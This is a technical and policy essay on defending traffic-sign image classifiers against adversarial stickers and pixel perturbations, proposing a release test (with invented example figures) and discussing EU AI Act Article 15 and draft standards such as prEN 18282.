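A second classifier helps only on the images that the first gets wrong and the second gets right. In transfer tests by Kuvshinova and colleagues, their ViT pattern changed 52.5% of ViT's labels and 98.3% of ResNet101's. By a rough calculation, both labels must change on at least 52.5 + 98.3 − 100 = 50.8% of images, however little the two sets overlap. Adding ResNet101 as a backup would therefore leave the attack almost as effective as before, although the two designs are very different.

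DeiT would be a better partner, even though it is also a transformer. The same pattern changed 32.8% of its labels, so it changes both models' labels on at most 32.8% of images, and on about 17% if the changes are independent. A difference in architecture is therefore a poor guide to whether two models' errors are independent. The developer can find out only by running both models on the same attacked images and counting how often they fail together.

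Two models that are both wrong may still disagree, which gives a warning. Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" pattern rarely produced that label on other networks, although it often caused them to misclassify images. But that experiment had 1,000 classes, and two models that classify only a dozen speed limits are more likely to give the same wrong answer by chance. An attacker who knows about both models can also fit one pattern to both, as Huang and colleagues did with many CLIP encoders.

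### Refusal when the system is uncertain

The simplest way for a vision system to refuse is to reject any label below a confidence threshold, but a threshold of, say, 90% would have accepted both the panda labeled a gibbon at 99.3% confidence and the banana labeled a toaster at 99%. Disagreement between models, frames or sensors is a better reason to refuse, but an adaptive attacker will look for patterns that make them agree on a wrong label.

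The car must also do something when the system refuses to read a sign. For a speed limit, it can keep the last confirmed value and ask the driver to check. For a stop sign, doing nothing after a refusal has the same effect as missing the sign. An attacker may want to cause refusals, since enough of them would make drivers switch the system off. Tests should therefore report refusals separately from correct and wrong readings.

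### Monitoring and replacement

A sticker that causes every passing car to misread a speed limit sign produces many identical errors at one place. The manufacturer can look for signs whose reading suddenly changed, although a real change in the limit looks the same until someone checks. If the cars all run the same model, their agreement doesn't show that the reading is correct, because the same sticker can cause the same error in all of them.

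The car can check its lens by averaging many frames taken minutes apart. The scenery blurs into a smooth grey, while a film on the lens or a fixed digital pattern stays in place and becomes visible. Dirt will also trigger an alarm, which is useful because the lens then needs cleaning. This proposed defence is untested, and an attacker who controls the camera link could defeat it by inserting the pattern only when a sign appears.

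Responding quickly matters as much as detecting the attack. If 500 cars a day pass an altered sign and 20% of them misread it, there will be 100 misreadings a day. If the manufacturer notices after two days and needs another two weeks to install a new model, the total will be about 1,600. If it can tell all cars to ignore their cameras at that location as soon as it notices, the total will be about 200.

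An attack pattern made for one model may still work on its replacement. When Kuvshinova and colleagues tested Wide ResNet101 on sparse patterns computed for other networks, every pattern changed at least 71.5% of the model's labels, so replacing a ResNet101 with it would give little protection. Before releasing a replacement, the developer should test it on the captured pattern and on new ones computed for it.

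### A release test

The developer should fix all settings before the test, including filters and refusal thresholds, and use the same settings and images throughout. Otherwise he could quote clean accuracy with a filter switched off and accuracy under attack with it switched on. The test then has these parts:

1. **Unaltered images.** Measure clean accuracy, and accuracy with rain, fog, dirt and low light.
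2. **Random pixels.** Change the same number of pixels as the attacks will, by the same amounts, and average over many random draws. This gives the damage that any attacker could do without a search.
3. **A universal pattern from a surrogate.** Train several models of different designs on separately collected sign photographs, compute a pattern on each, and report the most harmful one. Then compute another on the product's own weights, because someone may extract them from a car.
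4. **Sparse attacks on each image.** Use both a gradient method and random search, at several pixel counts. Count an image as safe only if every attack fails.
5. **Patches.** Try one and two rectangles of different shapes at all positions, first digitally and then in print.
6. **An adaptive attack on the full pipeline.** The search must include cropping, filtering, voting and refusal, and the attacker succeeds only if the car acts on a wrong limit. Where a step has no useful gradient, use a smoother imitation of it or random search.

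The following figures are invented to show how to read the results. They are percentages of all test images. Clean accuracy is 97% in every row because the settings never change.

| Test | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Random pixels, 1% | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Universal pattern from a surrogate, 1% | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Universal pattern from the product's weights, 1% | 78 | 12 | 10 |
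| Separate sparse attack on each image, 1% | 31 | 14 | 55 |
| Patch, 3%, computed on the classifier alone | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Patch, 3%, computed on the full pipeline | 44 | 9 | 47 |

The surrogate's pattern lowers accuracy only three points more than random pixels do, so most of the success of an attacker without the weights comes from the model's general sensitivity to noise. An attacker who has the weights can search for a pattern that lowers accuracy another 12 points. The last two rows show that an attacker who accounts for the refusal step can turn many refusals into wrong readings.

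The row to base the release decision on depends on the product. For the car, it is the last row, because a sticker is the attack a stranger could carry out. The separate sparse attack matters mainly for the map service, where a score of 31% would be a strong reason not to let uploads change the map automatically.

Physical tests need many repetitions. If a sticker fails in all n independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. That is 63% for three runs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. Runs on one sunny afternoon are not independent, so the developer also has to vary the weather, time of day and speed. Even 300 failures are evidence only about the stickers tested.

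### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest general duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15* requires developers of these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life, and to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

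Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples. It doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

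In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions by comparing them with machine learning research. They distinguish robustness to natural changes in the data from robustness to attack, and the random-pixel control in the release test helps a developer do the same.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

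Even in 2028, Article 15 will not apply directly to the sign reader in the car. Vehicle law falls under Section B of Annex I, and the amended Act exempts products in that section from most of the high-risk rules. Instead, under the European Commission's *Article 109*, new implementing acts on vehicle safety must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when they concern AI safety components. The effect on sign readers will depend on those acts.

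It also depends on what counts as a safety component. The 2026 amendment's explanatory text excludes functions meant solely to assist the user or add convenience, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A sign reader that only displays a reminder might fall outside the definition, but one that controls the car's speed is much harder to exclude.

Article 15 would apply more directly if a road authority used the same classifier as a safety component in traffic management, which is an Annex III use. Under the transitional rules, a system on the market before December 2027 needs to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date (public authorities have until August 2030 in any case). A supplier could therefore have a reason to keep an old model even when a newly discovered pattern calls for replacing it promptly. The amendment doesn't specify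 whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

### Technical standards, and whether they set a number

A developer who follows a European standard that the Commission has officially listed is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The relevant draft for attacks is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is meant to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15.

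The draft has separate clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing, and acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but neither the scope nor the introduction gives a minimum accuracy. CEN-CENELEC also state in the draft that nobody can eliminate all the risks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a developer can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

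The draft's definition of "adversarial example" could cause trouble because it specifies a small perturbation. This describes a faint pattern well but fits a bright sticker only if "small" refers to area. The draft defines "model evasion" more broadly, to cover any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. A developer who tests only faint changes would satisfy the narrower definition at best.

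Public comments on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. That month, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development, along with a standard on measuring the accuracy of computer vision. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes another project on accuracy, which began only in August 2026.

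CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut in which the bodies skip the final vote on a draft if its consultation ends positively, and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18282, they could publish sooner, but a well-founded objection to the attack tests might have to wait for the second edition.

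The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, lists 14 October 2026 as the date it starts to apply. The standard covers a company's procedures, so a developer can't use it to decide how often a sign reader may fail under attack.

Two other documents are useful for organising the work. The voluntary 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST gives a common vocabulary for what an attacker knows and wants. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, helps manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI and build an evidence-based argument that they have met them. Both are frameworks, and neither sets a pass mark for robust accuracy.

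A single accuracy threshold for all vision systems would be hard to set. The tenth-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would pass a 60% threshold when an attack makes faint changes to the image, but fall far below it when an attack changes 20 pixels. A useful threshold has to specify how much an attacker may change the image, which attacks are tested and the consequences of an error, which differ between a car and a photo album. For now, developers have to set their own thresholds and justify them.

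### Whether security should come before ordinary errors

The frequency of ordinary errors is a strong argument for putting them first. Every car encounters rain, dirt and faded signs, while no documented criminal case involves an optimised pattern used against a deployed camera.

Defences can also cause errors on clean images. Saxena and colleagues' certified sign reader lost 5.5 percentage points of clean accuracy in exchange for a guaranteed accuracy of 60% on signs with a patch of limited size. If the ordinary network failed on every patched sign and all errors were equally harmful, the defence would be guaranteed to reduce total errors only when at least 5.5/(5.5 + 60) of signs, or about one in 12, carried such a patch. Patched signs are far rarer than that on any road.

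The case for making security a release condition starts with the fact that errors are not all equally harmful, because an attacker can choose the junction where a mistake does the most damage. If an error he causes is 1,000 times as harmful as an average one, the break-even point falls to about one sign in 11,000. The same attack also works on other cars that run the same software. Past incident counts are a weak guide to this risk, because a published pattern could spread within days, while cars stay on the road for many years.

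Both sides can accept measures that don't reduce accuracy on clean images, so every release should include codes on camera frames, a fast way to switch off the camera's reading at one location, and random-pixel tests. Training on noise also reduces clean accuracy very little. The two sides disagree about measures such as masking and adversarial training, which usually make the system perform worse when it isn't under attack.

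For the car, the present evidence favours fixing ordinary errors before giving up several points of accuracy to resist attacks, provided that the manufacturer has tested printed stickers and can respond quickly when one works. For the map service, an attacker can try thousands of altered files from home at almost no cost, and one success can send a wrong speed limit to every car that uses the map. The map service's classifier should therefore have to resist attacks before it is released, and if it can't, a person should approve each change to the map.
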